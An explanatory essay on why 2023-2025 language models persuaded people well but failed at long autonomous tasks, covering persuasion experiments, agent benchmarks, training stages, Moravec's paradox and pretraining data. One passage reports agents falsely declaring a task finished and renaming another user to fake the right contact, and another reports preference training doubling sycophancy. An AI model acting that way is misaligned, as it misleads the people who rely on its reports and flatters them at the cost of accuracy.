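# Why language model training favors persuasive skill over autonomous competence

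## The uneven profile and how language models are trained

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one piece at a time by predicting what comes next. Developers train these models in several stages, and the finished model has a capability profile, a pattern of strengths and weaknesses across kinds of task. Between roughly 2023 and 2025, models could change people's political opinions in a short conversation about as well as many human persuaders, and in some experiments better. The same models usually failed at long computer tasks when left to work on their own. This seems odd at first, because computers could carry out long procedures without error decades before they could hold a conversation.

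### A conversation and a day's work

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked adults in the United Kingdom to rate their agreement with statements on a political issue, from 0 to 100, before and after a text chat with a model instructed to argue for a particular position. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes. The August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved average agreement by 8.62 percentage points, and the March 2025 version moved it by 11.76.

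*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), written mostly by researchers at the research organization METR, describes a programming job that takes a skilled person about eight hours. A Python program that tests trading strategies on past data runs too slowly, and the worker has to write custom code for a graphics processor to make it thirty times faster without losing any of its functions. Models of the time rarely completed tasks this long. Even OpenAI's o3 succeeded only about half the time on tasks that take people around 110 minutes.

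*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o on 175 office tasks in a simulated software firm, with a code repository, shared files, a project tracker and a chat program full of simulated colleagues. GPT-4o completed 8.6 percent of the tasks. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3 percent. GPT-4o's low score contrasts clearly with its persuasion results, though the comparison is loose because the persuasion and office experiments may have used different versions of the model.

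### What the two skills are and how researchers measure them

Persuasion means changing what a person believes or does through communication. Researchers usually measure it by taking the average final rating among people who met a persuader and subtracting the average in a control group that did not. If the persuaded group ends at 58 and the control group at 48, the effect is 10 points. The control group matters because people's ratings also drift for reasons unrelated to the argument. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used a stricter control in which people also chatted with a model, but about a neutral topic. This removes any effect of merely chatting with a machine.

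The number is an average taken minutes after the conversation, and it does not measure how many people changed sides. In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's original effect remained a month later.

Autonomous competence is the ability to complete multi-step tasks using tools and without human help. It is usually measured by the share of tasks completed. In TheAgentCompany, each task has a list of checkpoints, such as copying a repository, building a program from it and starting a server, and a small script usually checks each one. The agent (a model connected to tools that let it act) gets full credit only if it passes every checkpoint.

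Some of the failures there were strange. One agent had to ask a colleague whom it should introduce itself to next. It asked properly and got a name, then declared the task finished without writing to that person. Another could not find the right person in the chat program, so it renamed a different user to match. Scores were generally low on tasks that needed the chat program. The models did well in short exchanges where talking was the whole task and badly in long tasks where it was one step among many, so their strengths and weaknesses do not divide neatly into talking and acting.

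### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing. Developers gather an enormous amount of existing text and repeatedly adjust the model to assign a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. Given "Water freezes at zero degrees", a good model puts most of its probability on "Celsius". People don't have to grade the predictions, because the text already contains the next token. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of the process because the Allen Institute for AI released the data and intermediate versions of its models along with the final ones. The pretraining data contained 5.9 trillion tokens from web pages, academic papers, code repositories and other sources. For the larger model, pretraining and two short follow-up stages took about 47 of the 56 days on the computing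 cluster. Pretraining was the normal starting point by 2020, when OpenAI introduced GPT-3.

A model fresh from pretraining continues text, which is different from doing what a user asks. Developers close part of that gap by training the model to imitate good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this stage for the InstructGPT models. The researchers hired 40 contractors and assembled a training set of about 13,000 prompts with example answers. A typical prompt might ask for five ways to regain enthusiasm for a career. A contractor writes a good list, and the model is trained to predict it one token at a time, as in pretraining, which makes the model more likely to produce that list.

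In preference optimization, people compare answers instead of writing them. For example, given a prompt for a story in which a bear goes to the beach and befriends a seal, the model writes several versions and a contractor ranks them. Developers use many of these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how a person would judge an answer. They then use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Christiano and colleagues developed the idea in 2017 on simulated robots and Atari games, and Stiennon and colleagues had applied it to summaries by 2020. Contractors preferred the answers of a small version of InstructGPT, trained this way, to those of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times its size. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same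 rate. Because both groups judged single answers, the result measures approval rather than finished work. Direct preference optimization, introduced in 2023, learns from the same kind of comparison without a separate reward model.

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes imitation followed by preference training as the standard recipe that InstructGPT pioneered, which dates its spread to 2022 and 2023. The paper adds a stage, which it names reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program replaces the human judge. A prompt might pose a math problem with a known answer or ask for exactly three paragraphs, and the model receives a fixed reward if its reply passes the program's check. The method extends naturally to code, because a computer can run the tests.

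Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks became a normal part of training during 2025. It is the last stage of training for Olmo 3, from December of that year. After the first release, the team continued their best run for another 21 days on 224 processors. Multiplying processors by days puts that extension alone at about 12 percent of the processor time of the main pretraining run.

This order of training stages is typical but not fixed. Ettinger and colleagues included instructions and worked reasoning in the base model's training, before the later stages began. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) still describes the usual pipeline as imitation, then training a reward model, then optimizing against it, while *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, reports that developers often skip preference training when they want reasoning or agent work. The collection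 also notes that reinforcement learning reshapes attempts a model already makes and cannot strengthen one that never occurs. This limit matters for long tasks because a model that never finishes an eight-hour job never earns a reward from a pass-or-fail test.

### Three things that "favors" can mean

Saying that training favors persuasion may mean that models see more examples of persuasion, and get more feedback on it, than they do for long work done alone. There is some evidence for this. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) follows the smaller Olmo 3 model through its training stages and finds that sycophantic agreement, going along with the user at the expense of accuracy, more than doubles after preference training and persists through the reinforcement learning that comes next. So preference training can change social behavior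 a great deal. But agreeing with someone is close to the opposite of changing their mind, and 125,000 of the comparisons in that stage paired an answer from a large model with one from a tiny model, with no human rater choosing between them.

Among the office tasks, Xu and colleagues found that agents did better at software engineering than at administration and finance, although many people would find the engineering harder. They suggest that developers had concentrated on coding, where public data is plentiful and there are several well-known tests, while companies keep their administrative and financial records private. They did not test this hypothesis. If they are right, the supply of training material affects which tasks a model does well, even among those it does alone.

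"Favors" may instead mean that persuasion needs less skill to count as success. A shift of ten points is a strong result in this field, yet it moves the average participant by only a tenth of the scale. A model that argues weakly in its third message can do better in its fourth. An agent that passes nine checkpoints out of ten has failed. Xu and colleagues' own figures show how much the scoring rule matters. They also report a softer score, in which half the credit depends on the points earned along the way and half on full completion:

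partial score = 0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × (1 if every checkpoint passes, otherwise 0)

Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 39.3 percent on this score. Since it fully completed 30.3 percent of the tasks, it must have earned about 48 percent of the available points on average. Grading agents by average progress, as persuasion researchers grade conversations, would make the failure look much milder.

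Researchers may also hold the two skills to different standards. A persuasion experiment may compare the model with a control group that heard no argument, or with crowd workers recruited online. In studies of autonomous work, Kwa and colleagues timed their tasks on professionals with about five years of relevant experience, and Xu and colleagues lacked the resources for a human comparison. Even against human persuaders, models had mixed results in this period. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some studies found models equal to or better than human writers and others found them worse, and it attributes much of the spread to differences in context. Later work used stronger human comparisons. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people who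 had an incentive to succeed, and the 2026 experiments used championship debaters, whom the models still beat.

All three claims could be true, but they need different tests. Testing the claim about signal requires changing the training and seeing whether the profile changes too. Changing the scoring rule or the human comparison can create or shrink a gap even when the model stays the same.

### Candidate explanations

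The profile was clearest from about 2023 to 2025, and whether it still holds in late 2026 is an open matter that needs testing. Both sides of the comparison have been moving. Kwa and colleagues found that the length of task a model could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so an explanation that makes long work impossible in principle would already be in trouble. The candidates are these:

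- Human intuition is a poor guide to what machines find difficult, an idea that goes back to Hans Moravec's work on robotics in 1988.
- Pretraining text contains a great deal of argument and few complete records of people carrying out long jobs.
- Predicting what people write may teach a model something about what they believe and how they respond.
- Preference optimization rewards answers that raters like, and pleasing a rater has something in common with winning over a listener.
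- Errors accumulate: under the simplest assumptions in Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, where every step is equally risky and no mistake can be repaired, a model that gets 99 percent of steps right finishes a 100-step task only 37 percent of the time.
- A model can put more facts into a short conversation than a person can, and the quantity of information may do much of the persuading.
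- Judging a short argument costs little, while judging a day of software work costs a lot.
- Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks became common only after models were already good at conversation, so training for finished work had less time to take effect.
- Researchers compared persuasive models with ordinary people and working agents with professionals, which would produce some of the gap without any difference in training.

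## Moravec's paradox, from 1988 to computer-using agents

Moravec's paradox, the oldest of these explanations, comes from robotics. It is the observation that people misjudge which tasks are hard to give to a machine. Many things people do without thinking are harder to program than many that take them effort. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) observed that computers reached an adult's level at checkers or on intelligence tests fairly easily, while nobody could give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move about.

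Researchers had learned this slowly. Yu Su, a computer scientist at Ohio State University, recounts the history in his essay *Computer Use*. A program from 1956 proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, a founding work of modern logic. Ten years later, Marvin Minsky's laboratory at MIT asked a group of undergraduates to spend the summer on a task that seemed easier, writing a program to describe the objects in an image. The work continued for years, and programs did not describe images well until the 2010s.

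### Why old skills look easy

Moravec explained the pattern by the age of the skills. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has had a long time to improve these abilities. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People are still bad at it, so they have to concentrate, and they mistake the effort for a sign that the task itself is difficult. Seeing and walking seem trivial because people aren't conscious of the enormous amount of work their brains are doing.

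Moravec (2000), in *Ripples and Puddles*, used the example of a clerk doing accounts. Bookkeeping is at most about ten thousand years old and relies on abilities that evolved for handling objects and following instructions. Most of the clerk's effort goes into ignoring the noise down the hall, the smell of the ink and worries about family, distractions that a calculator doesn't have. Moravec also pointed out that one missed digit can ruin a whole calculation, whereas a forager who drops a berry loses very little. On this account, machines should be best at long, exact procedures, but a language model that loses its place halfway through an office task looks more like the distracted clerk than the calculator.

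Moravec also tried to put a number on the hidden work. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) he started from the retina, which detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection:

100 instructions × 1,000,000 points × 10 times a second = 1 billion instructions a second

The brain is about 100,000 times the size of the retina, which gives an estimate of 100 trillion instructions a second for the whole brain. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, had chess chips equivalent to about 3 trillion instructions a second, roughly one thirtieth of that. The brain estimate is crude, since it assumes the rest of the brain does about as much computing for its size as the retina. But it defines "easy" and "hard" by the amount of computing a task needs, and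 it implies that hard tasks become possible as computers get faster.

### What this implies for language models

Writing is a few thousand years old and speech is young compared with sight, so Moravec's argument seems to predict that machines would learn to talk before they learned to fold laundry. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) drew that conclusion. Erdil, then at the research organization Epoch AI, thought that a skill's age alone was not enough to explain how hard it is for machines, because basic communication is old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He therefore added a second condition, that evolution must have rewarded getting better at the skill. Being good at communicating brings an animal little advantage when the others around it are bad at it. He also gave weight to training data, because a model can read far more than a person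 does in a lifetime.

The evolutionary explanation of Moravec's paradox accounts for chatbots arriving before household robots. It does much less to explain why models handle a persuasive conversation better than a day of software work, because programming and mathematics are even younger than speech. Erdil listed software engineering among the jobs that AI would automate early, for the same reasons that language was easy: the skill is new, and there is plenty of code to learn from. Models did well on short programming tasks but struggled with long ones. Ten-minute and eight-hour tasks draw on a skill of the same evolutionary age, so that age can't explain why the longer tasks were harder.

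Moravec's argument gives little guidance on when computers should have become persuasive, because the answer depends on whether persuasion counts as language or as a social skill. Language evolved recently, so computers should acquire it early, whereas social skills should come near the end. Moravec's 1998 paper compares human abilities to a landscape that rising computer power gradually floods, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess in the foothills, and "social interaction" on the highest peaks beside locomotion and hand-eye coordination. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) still lists socializing and recognizing emotions among the things that are easy for people and very hard for computers.

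### Computer use as the modern version

Using a computer fits the paradox better. Most office workers can file an expense claim or change a delivery address without much thought. Su calls computer use the modern form of the paradox. He notes that in 2025 several laboratories showed gold-medal performance on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, while agents that use a computer the way a person does completed about 30 to 60 percent of the tasks on academic tests. Most of those tasks were simpler than what real users would want done, and he estimates that many uses need a success rate of 95 percent or more. He expected agents to improve on these 2025 scores, though possibly slowly.

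He gives several reasons for the difficulty. The agent can see a program's buttons and menus but not its underlying rules, so it has to work out what each action will do. Conventions also vary between websites. One shop requires an address before payment and another takes payment first, and what one project tracker calls an issue, another calls a ticket or a card. In mathematics, by contrast, the rules stay the same from one problem to the next. The agent also lacks personal context. Someone ordering groceries knows which brands the household likes and when to buy the cheaper version, but would find it tedious to write all that down, and may not know what they prefer until they see the options.

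Su's last reason is tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing a job and rarely write down, such as who has to approve a certain kind of purchase. He argues that the internet holds mostly the polished results of people's work, so a model can read a finished research paper but not the failed experiments and changes of plan behind it.

Su keeps Moravec's pattern but attributes it mostly to missing information rather than evolution. People have used graphical screens for only a few decades, too short a time for evolution to have shaped that skill. Reading a cluttered display does draw on much older visual abilities, and Su includes perception in his account, but unfamiliar interfaces, unstated preferences and undocumented procedures all involve information the model never received.

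### Narayanan's critique

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, rejects the paradox altogether in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay from January 2026. His first complaint is that nobody has tested it. A test would need a sample of tasks, a measure of how hard each one is for people and for machines, and a graph of one against the other. The choice of sample is where he thinks the idea goes wrong. Tasks can be easy or hard for people and easy or hard for computers, which gives four combinations. His own examples fill them:

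| | Easy for people | Hard for people |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for computers** | Judging how bright an image is | Searching the web |
| **Hard for computers** | Playing soccer | Predicting which songs will be hits |

Programmers solve problems like image brightness every day, and nobody writes about it. Hit songs attract little serious research because there is almost no progress to report. The talk is about soccer and web search because soccer is a skill people have, which shows it is possible, and web search does something people cannot do for themselves.

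Suppose someone lists 100 tasks and 25 fall in each cell. Half the tasks that people find hard are hard for computers, and so are half the tasks that people find easy, so difficulty for people doesn't predict difficulty for computers. If the list leaves out the 25 tasks that are easy for both, like image brightness, and the 25 that are hard for both, like hit songs, every remaining task is easy for one and hard for the other. The paradox then looks like a law of nature. Narayanan concludes that the paradox describes what AI researchers think is worth working on.

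A forum post, *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic*, reached a similar view, arguing that people remember the surprising cases. It addressed only the popular version of the paradox, in which what is hard for humans is easy for machines and vice versa, and suggested that Moravec's own claim was probably narrower. One reply argued that the narrower claim still holds, because computer vision remained worse than human sight and expensive to run. The same point applies to Narayanan's argument, since leaving out some kinds of tasks does not refute a comparison between formal reasoning and perception.

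Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. Moravec had in mind 1970s programs that planned how to stack blocks, and Narayanan replies that such reasoning worked only in closed worlds with fully specified rules. Outside those worlds, reasoning needs common sense, which believers in the paradox usually count among the things that are hard for AI. He suggests that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill if it rests on everything that animal brains learned earlier.

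He explains the limits of machine reasoning differently, arguing that many fields have no automatic way to check an answer. A chess program can play millions of games and have each one scored immediately, but nobody can judge millions of legal arguments quickly and accurately. Limited knowledge of the world may also matter, as in medicine. The lack of automatic checking helps explain why models struggle with long, open-ended work, but it is hard to reconcile with their skill at persuasion, which has no automatic checker either. Lacking a checker may limit how sound a model's legal arguments are more than how convincing they are.

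His final worry is that people who feel safe from robots because of the paradox could be surprised by sudden progress. People cited computer vision as the standard hard problem until around 2012, when deep learning on graphics processors suddenly improved it. This example is evidence against treating hard problems as permanently hard, but less so against Moravec, who expected faster hardware to solve them.

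### Some partial tests

The popular version of Moravec's paradox implies a negative correlation between how hard tasks are for people and how hard they are for machines. A few studies now allow a rough check, though none of them samples tasks in general. *HUME* (2025) compared people and language models on 19 combinations of task and language and found a rank correlation of 0.52. A value of 1 would mean that the order of difficulty was the same for both, 0 that there was no relation, and −1 that the order was reversed.

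Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026), in *LEVANTE-bench*, gave models that can read images the same six kinds of test as 1,547 children aged 5 to 12. Psychologists had designed the tests for children, so the sample depended less on which problems interest AI researchers, although the team did select tests that suited the models. Difficulty for children correlated with difficulty for models, more strongly for the better models. The large exception was mental rotation, which requires telling a rotated shape from its mirror image. Every model scored close to chance on it. Six tests are a small sample, but the exception is in spatial perception, where Moravec would have expected one.

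In *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026), 23 models did small tasks that economists use to measure effort. The models added three numbers correctly every time, but correctly counted the zeros in a table of 150 digits only 27.2 percent of the time. This gap looks like Moravec's paradox, but the models also solved just 25 percent of small Sudoku puzzles, which take people some effort. Some of these failures may come from the study's limit on response length, and the best model at counting zeros, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was correct 85 percent of the time.

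So the idea that people and machines have opposite strengths fits the evidence poorly, and the idea that machines have special difficulty with space and perception fits it somewhat better.

### From evolution to written records

One part of Moravec's argument can hold without the appeal to evolution. In 2000 he noted that unconscious skills "elude observation", so a programmer cannot write rules for them. A language model doesn't need written rules, but it does need examples. A revised paradox would therefore be that models are weak at whatever people do without writing it down.

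In many cases the original evolutionary argument and the repaired version agree, because people seldom describe ancient skills such as catching a ball step by step. Comparing the two requires cases where they disagree. Filing a claim in a company's expense system is a very recent skill that leaves little public text, so it should be easy under the evolutionary argument and hard under the repaired version. Su's account of 2025 favors the repaired version. Reading emotions is the reverse case, an old skill that people write about at length in novels, advice columns and online arguments. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on written stories about what characters think and feel. Most scores on emotion were between 80 and 95 percent. On questions about what another person can see or otherwise perceive, the median was about 20 percent, slightly worse than guessing among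 four answers.

Tong and colleagues suggest Moravec's paradox as a possible explanation, but understanding emotions and taking another's viewpoint are both old social abilities, so age does not explain the difference between them. The written record might, because people write much more often about how others feel than about what someone across a table can see. This is a guess, since the study did not measure how often either subject appears in training text.

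Erdil's own figures raise a further difficulty for the evolutionary explanation. He estimates that the connections in a brain hold around 100 terabytes of information, about 250,000 times more than the human genome's 400 megabytes or so. Evolution could shape how a brain learns, but the genome is too small to hold most of what the brain ends up knowing. A child has to learn that from experience, so even ancient skills depend partly on what the learner has had a chance to observe. By March 2025, in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil was listing the supply of training data and the cost of feedback alongside comparisons with the brain.

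The repaired version also has weaknesses. The expense claims and the emotions were picked as examples after the results were known, a practice Narayanan objects to. Sudoku also fits the repaired version poorly, because the puzzle's rules and solving methods are easy to find in print. Programmers publish more of their work than almost any other profession, yet models struggled with long programming jobs. The repaired version can explain this only if finished code is a poor substitute for a record of how someone wrote it.

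The data explanation can at least be tested in a way that the evolutionary one cannot. Researchers could record people doing ordinary computer work, train one copy of a model on the recordings and another on the same amount of ordinary text, and compare the two on new tasks. If the model trained on recordings did much better, the missing ingredient would have been data, because the recordings would not change how long humans have been using screens.

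## What pretraining text contains: much argument, few records of action

Yu Su claims that the internet holds mostly the polished results of people's work. This is partly a claim about pretraining data, and one way to check it is to sort that data and count. Around 2020, a list of sources gave a fair idea of what a training collection contained. The Pile, a public collection from that year, contains 800 gigabytes of text from hand-picked sources. Developers soon wanted trillions of tokens, more than such sources could supply, and took most of their text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Two open datasets from 2024, FineWeb and DCLM, use only Common Crawl. Their makers filtered out junk but did not summarize what was left.

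### Sorting 200 billion tokens

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, built WebOrganizer, a tool that sorts web pages by topic and by format, meaning a page's style and purpose. They started with 1.6 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and kept about 200 billion after removing junk and duplicates. They then defined 24 topics and 24 formats. A large language model labelled a sample of pages, and the researchers trained a much smaller model to apply the same labels to the whole corpus. Every page gets one topic and one format, so an editorial about an election would count as politics and as nonfiction writing.

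Neither list has a category for persuasion, so any estimate has to come from the formats. Five of them mostly promote or judge something:

- product pages, at 11.5 percent of the corpus
- news and press releases from organizations, at 3.4 percent
- spam and advertisements, at 2.2 percent
- user reviews, at 1.9 percent
- organizations' descriptions of themselves, at 1.7 percent

Together they make up 20.7 percent, which can serve as a low estimate. A high estimate, 58.5 percent, also includes three formats in which people often argue for an opinion: personal blogs (22.9 percent, the largest format), comment sections and discussion forums (8.3 percent), and nonfiction writing (6.6 percent), which includes editorials.

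The range is wide because the categories are broad. A blog may describe a holiday, and nonfiction writing includes obituaries and memoirs. But speeches and court hearings count as transcripts, which neither estimate includes. The labels also contain errors. The small model's label matched the large model's on 91.8 percent of the pages where the large model was confident about the format.

Most of this text is also unlike the arguments in persuasion experiments, which are usually about politics. Pages about politics make up 7.9 percent of the corpus. Wettig and colleagues found that topic and format are close to independent, so multiplying the two shares gives a rough figure for political blogs, comments and essays:

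0.079 × (0.229 + 0.083 + 0.066) ≈ 0.03

That is about 3 percent of the corpus, or 6 billion tokens. Tutorials (3.6 percent), customer support pages (0.8), question-and-answer forums (0.8) and technical documentation (0.6) make up 5.8 percent. So this corpus probably contains more instructions for doing things than political argument. Any shortage of training text for agents must be of something more specific than writing about how to do a job.

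Developers also rarely train on the raw mixture. They often apply a quality filter first, which scores each page and keeps the best. Wettig and colleagues ran two such filters over their corpus. FineWeb-Edu looks for educational value, while the DCLM filter looks for text resembling a reference set made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. Adding up the formats in the same groups gives these percentages:

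| Formats | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion and reviews | 20.7 | 8.8 | 6.3 |
| Blogs, comments and nonfiction writing | 37.8 | 34.3 | 49.4 |
| Tutorials, support, questions and answers, documentation | 5.8 | 10.1 | 9.6 |

Both filters discard most of the advertising and nearly double the share of instructions, but they differ in how much opinion they keep. The DCLM filter raises the share of blogs, comments and essays to almost half, and the share of politics from 7.9 to 12.4 percent. Two models trained on web text may therefore have been exposed to quite different amounts of argument.

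Developers also supplement web pages with code, which makes up most of the pretraining text for some recent models. IQuest Research's *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes an open model for coding agents whose second stage of pretraining raised the share of code from 40 to 70 percent. A model like this was not trained on more argument than code, whatever the balance on the web.

### A tutorial and a trajectory

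The specific thing that agents may be missing is the trajectory, the record of an agent's actions and of what it observed after each one. ByteDance's Seed group, which builds agents that operate a computer through its screen, gives a precise definition in *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025). Each step consists of a thought, an action and an observation, and a trajectory is a sequence of such steps:

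trajectory = (thought 0, action 0, observation 0), (thought 1, action 1, observation 1), and so on

At each step the agent has to produce the next thought and action from its instructions and from what has happened so far.

Suppose the job is to find a shop's total sales for March from a file of invoices. A tutorial might tell the reader to open the file, select the rows dated March and add up the amounts. A trajectory for the same job could look like this:

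| Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| I need to know how the file is laid out. | Print the first few rows. | The columns are date, customer and amount. The first date is 03/04/2025. |
| March is month 03, so I want the dates that begin with 03. | Add up the amounts for those dates. | Error: "1,200" is text and cannot be added. |
| The commas are turning the amounts into text. | Remove the commas and add again. | 48,310 |
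| Some countries write the day first. A date that begins with a number above 12 would settle it. | Search for one. | 27/03/2025 |
| The day does come first, so that total was for the third day of every month. | Select the dates with 03 in the middle and add again. | 61,940 |

The tutorial is correct, but it leaves out everything that made the job difficult. The error message was the easier problem because it was obvious that something had gone wrong, whereas the first total looked reasonable but was wrong. A finished script in a code repository would remove the commas and read the dates properly, but it would not show how its author discovered that either was necessary. A model trained on many tutorials and scripts has had much more practice at continuing from a correct step than at deciding what to do after an error or questioning a number that looks fine.

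### What agent builders say is scarce

The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* describes agent trajectories as rare in human text, unlike mathematics and code. The team collected tutorials and published trajectories from the internet but soon exhausted them, and found especially little about Chinese-language applications. Much of this material listed actions without reasons. Models trained on it copied the actions, and their reasoning was unstable.

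The team's attempts to collect better records show why people have written so few of them. In a pilot study, they recorded people's actions and tried to add the reasoning afterwards, but this failed because it was almost impossible to work out what the person had been thinking. They then installed recording software on people's own computers and asked them to think aloud as they worked. Some were experts showing how to do complex tasks. Others were novices asked to solve unfamiliar tasks by searching the web and by trial and error. The novices' mistakes were useful data because an expert's smooth demonstration is much like a tutorial.

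Jiang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) made a similar complaint a few months earlier in *Hephaestus*. They wanted models to learn function calling, in which a model uses software by writing a command in the exact form the software accepts, and they argued that models learn this poorly from web archives. In 2026, *IQuest-Q1* still described suitable trajectories as scarce and limited to a few kinds of task.

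These teams all built datasets to solve the problem they describe, which gives them some reason to emphasize it. Jiang and colleagues searched a large web crawl for pages similar to a set of good examples and still had about 80 billion tokens after filtering, so the shortage seems to be relative. However, they were searching for documentation as well as records of action, and documentation, like a tutorial, explains what a command should do. The web therefore has plenty of text related to agents' work, but it is unclear from this figure how much of it records somebody doing that work.

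### Manufacturing the missing records

In 2025 and 2026, developers began to produce trajectories in bulk, mostly with the help of other language models, and to use them early in training. One method is continued pretraining, in which developers continue training an existing base model to predict the next token on a new mixture of text. Another is mid-training, a similar stage between general pretraining and fine-tuning.

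Jiang and colleagues continued pretraining a model on a corpus of 103 billion tokens, which combined the pages they had retrieved with software documentation, sequences of actions from public repositories and simulated agent runs. To decide how much agent data to use, they trained small models on different mixtures. Error was lowest when agent data made up about 36 percent of the mixture and the rest was split about equally between ordinary text and code. Their final model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 9.6 percent higher than Llama-3-8B across three agent benchmarks. It was also given instruction training after the continued pretraining, so the new corpus may not account for all of the improvement.

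Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a group at Alibaba that does not include Yu Su, separated the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning more carefully. They continued pretraining a Qwen3 base model on about 300 billion tokens, then fine-tuned both it and the original model on each of three datasets. On the English version of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the retrained model scored 4.5, 11.3 and 14.3 points higher than the original with the three datasets. Across four tests, the average gain was about 6 points with each dataset.

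The data came in two kinds. For the simpler kind, a language model read a question and wrote a plan and a first action, such as a search query. Nobody ran the search, so these examples contain no observations. The more complex kind started with an old trajectory, including the real results of each action, and added several alternatives the agent could have chosen at each step.

In a smaller experiment with 50 billion tokens, the simple kind alone raised the BrowseComp score from 26.9 to 31.4 percent. Replacing part of it with the elaborate kind left the score unchanged. Compared with the simple data alone, the combination scored about 3 points higher on the Chinese version of the test and about 3 points lower on GAIA, a more general test. The simple data contains no observations or recovery from mistakes, so it should have helped less if these were the main thing missing from pretraining.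 However, the comparison model had no extra pretraining, so some of the gain might have come from training on another 50 billion tokens of almost anything.

### Rebuilding how programmers wrote their code

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Understanding by Reconstruction*. They complain that finished repositories leave out the planning and debugging behind the result, much as Yu Su complains about research papers. They took about 300,000 repositories from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and had a language model write a plausible history for each one. In these histories, a main agent plans the project and decides the order of the files, and other agents read the files they need and write new ones. The researchers replaced the invented contents of each file with the real code. They also made a version with improved reasoning, keeping a rewritten thought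 only if it made the real code easier to predict.

This produced 4 billion tokens. The team then trained copies of Llama-3-8B on 20 billion tokens each, so the amount of training cannot explain a difference between them. Their training text was the same except for 12 percent of the mixture, which contained either the raw repositories or the reconstructed histories.

The differences were small. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the score rose from 34.8 percent with raw code to 37.2 percent with the improved histories, or four more problems. Scores on a test of understanding long pieces of code rose by 2 to 3 points. On APTBench, which tests base models on separate parts of agents' work, the average rose from 29.0 to 29.7, or to 30.1 with the histories whose reasoning the team had left unchanged. Some results got worse, including one planning score that fell from 16.1 to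 10.4.

Finished code had a much larger effect. A baseline model without the raw repositories in that part of its mixture solved 16.5 percent of the HumanEval problems, less than half as many as the model that had them. HumanEval problems are short, though, so this is little evidence of how well either model would do a job that takes all day.

The reconstructed histories are also a poor test of whether mistakes matter. Because the researchers put the final version of every file into the record, the agents in it never write a bug or have to look for one. The experiment shows that adding plans and a sensible order of work to finished code helps a little, but not whether including the failures would help more.

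### Trajectories by the million

Another approach is to have agents redo real programming jobs. *No Second Run* (SII and Xinxu AI, 2026), an account of training a base model on 11.8 trillion tokens, describes this method. The team turned 220,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code, into tasks that an agent could attempt and a program could check. Open models then worked on the tasks through nine agent programs. After filtering, 1.1 million trajectories remained, with more than 100 billion tokens in total. They averaged around 90,000 tokens each, about the length of a novel.

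Including other agent data, the total was 134 billion tokens, about 1 percent of the model's training data. After light fine-tuning, the model had the highest average on four agent benchmarks among the fully trained models in the comparison, which is impressive for its size. But the other models differed in much more than their share of trajectories, so the comparison can't show how much that 1 percent contributed.

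*IQuest-Q1* describes a similar approach, in which developers built more than a million tasks from code repositories, had an agent attempt each one, and kept the valid and complete trajectories for mid-training. Before testing whether the model could do the tasks, they also measured how well it predicted trajectories it had not seen. That measurement is a useful check on the data explanation. If ordinary pretraining text lacks records of action, a model trained only on that text should predict trajectories unusually poorly, and its predictions should improve as developers add trajectories to its training data.

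### Programmers already leave records

One objection is that programmers do record their work. Version-control software saves a history of their changes, and a pull request often comes with a discussion and test results. On issue threads, people report an error, try a suggestion and come back with a different error, so a full thread is very close to a trajectory.

The difficulties in *No Second Run* show what these records leave out. A pull request might have an incomplete description or combine several jobs. Some tests required a function with a particular name when the description only explained what it should do, so a correct solution could fail. For each pull request, the team's agents had to rebuild the software environment, write proper instructions and produce matching tests. They succeeded with more than 84 percent of the pull requests collected, so most of the records were usable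 despite their gaps. The agents then redid the work to supply the intermediate steps, so the trajectories show how a language model solved the problem, not how the original programmer did.

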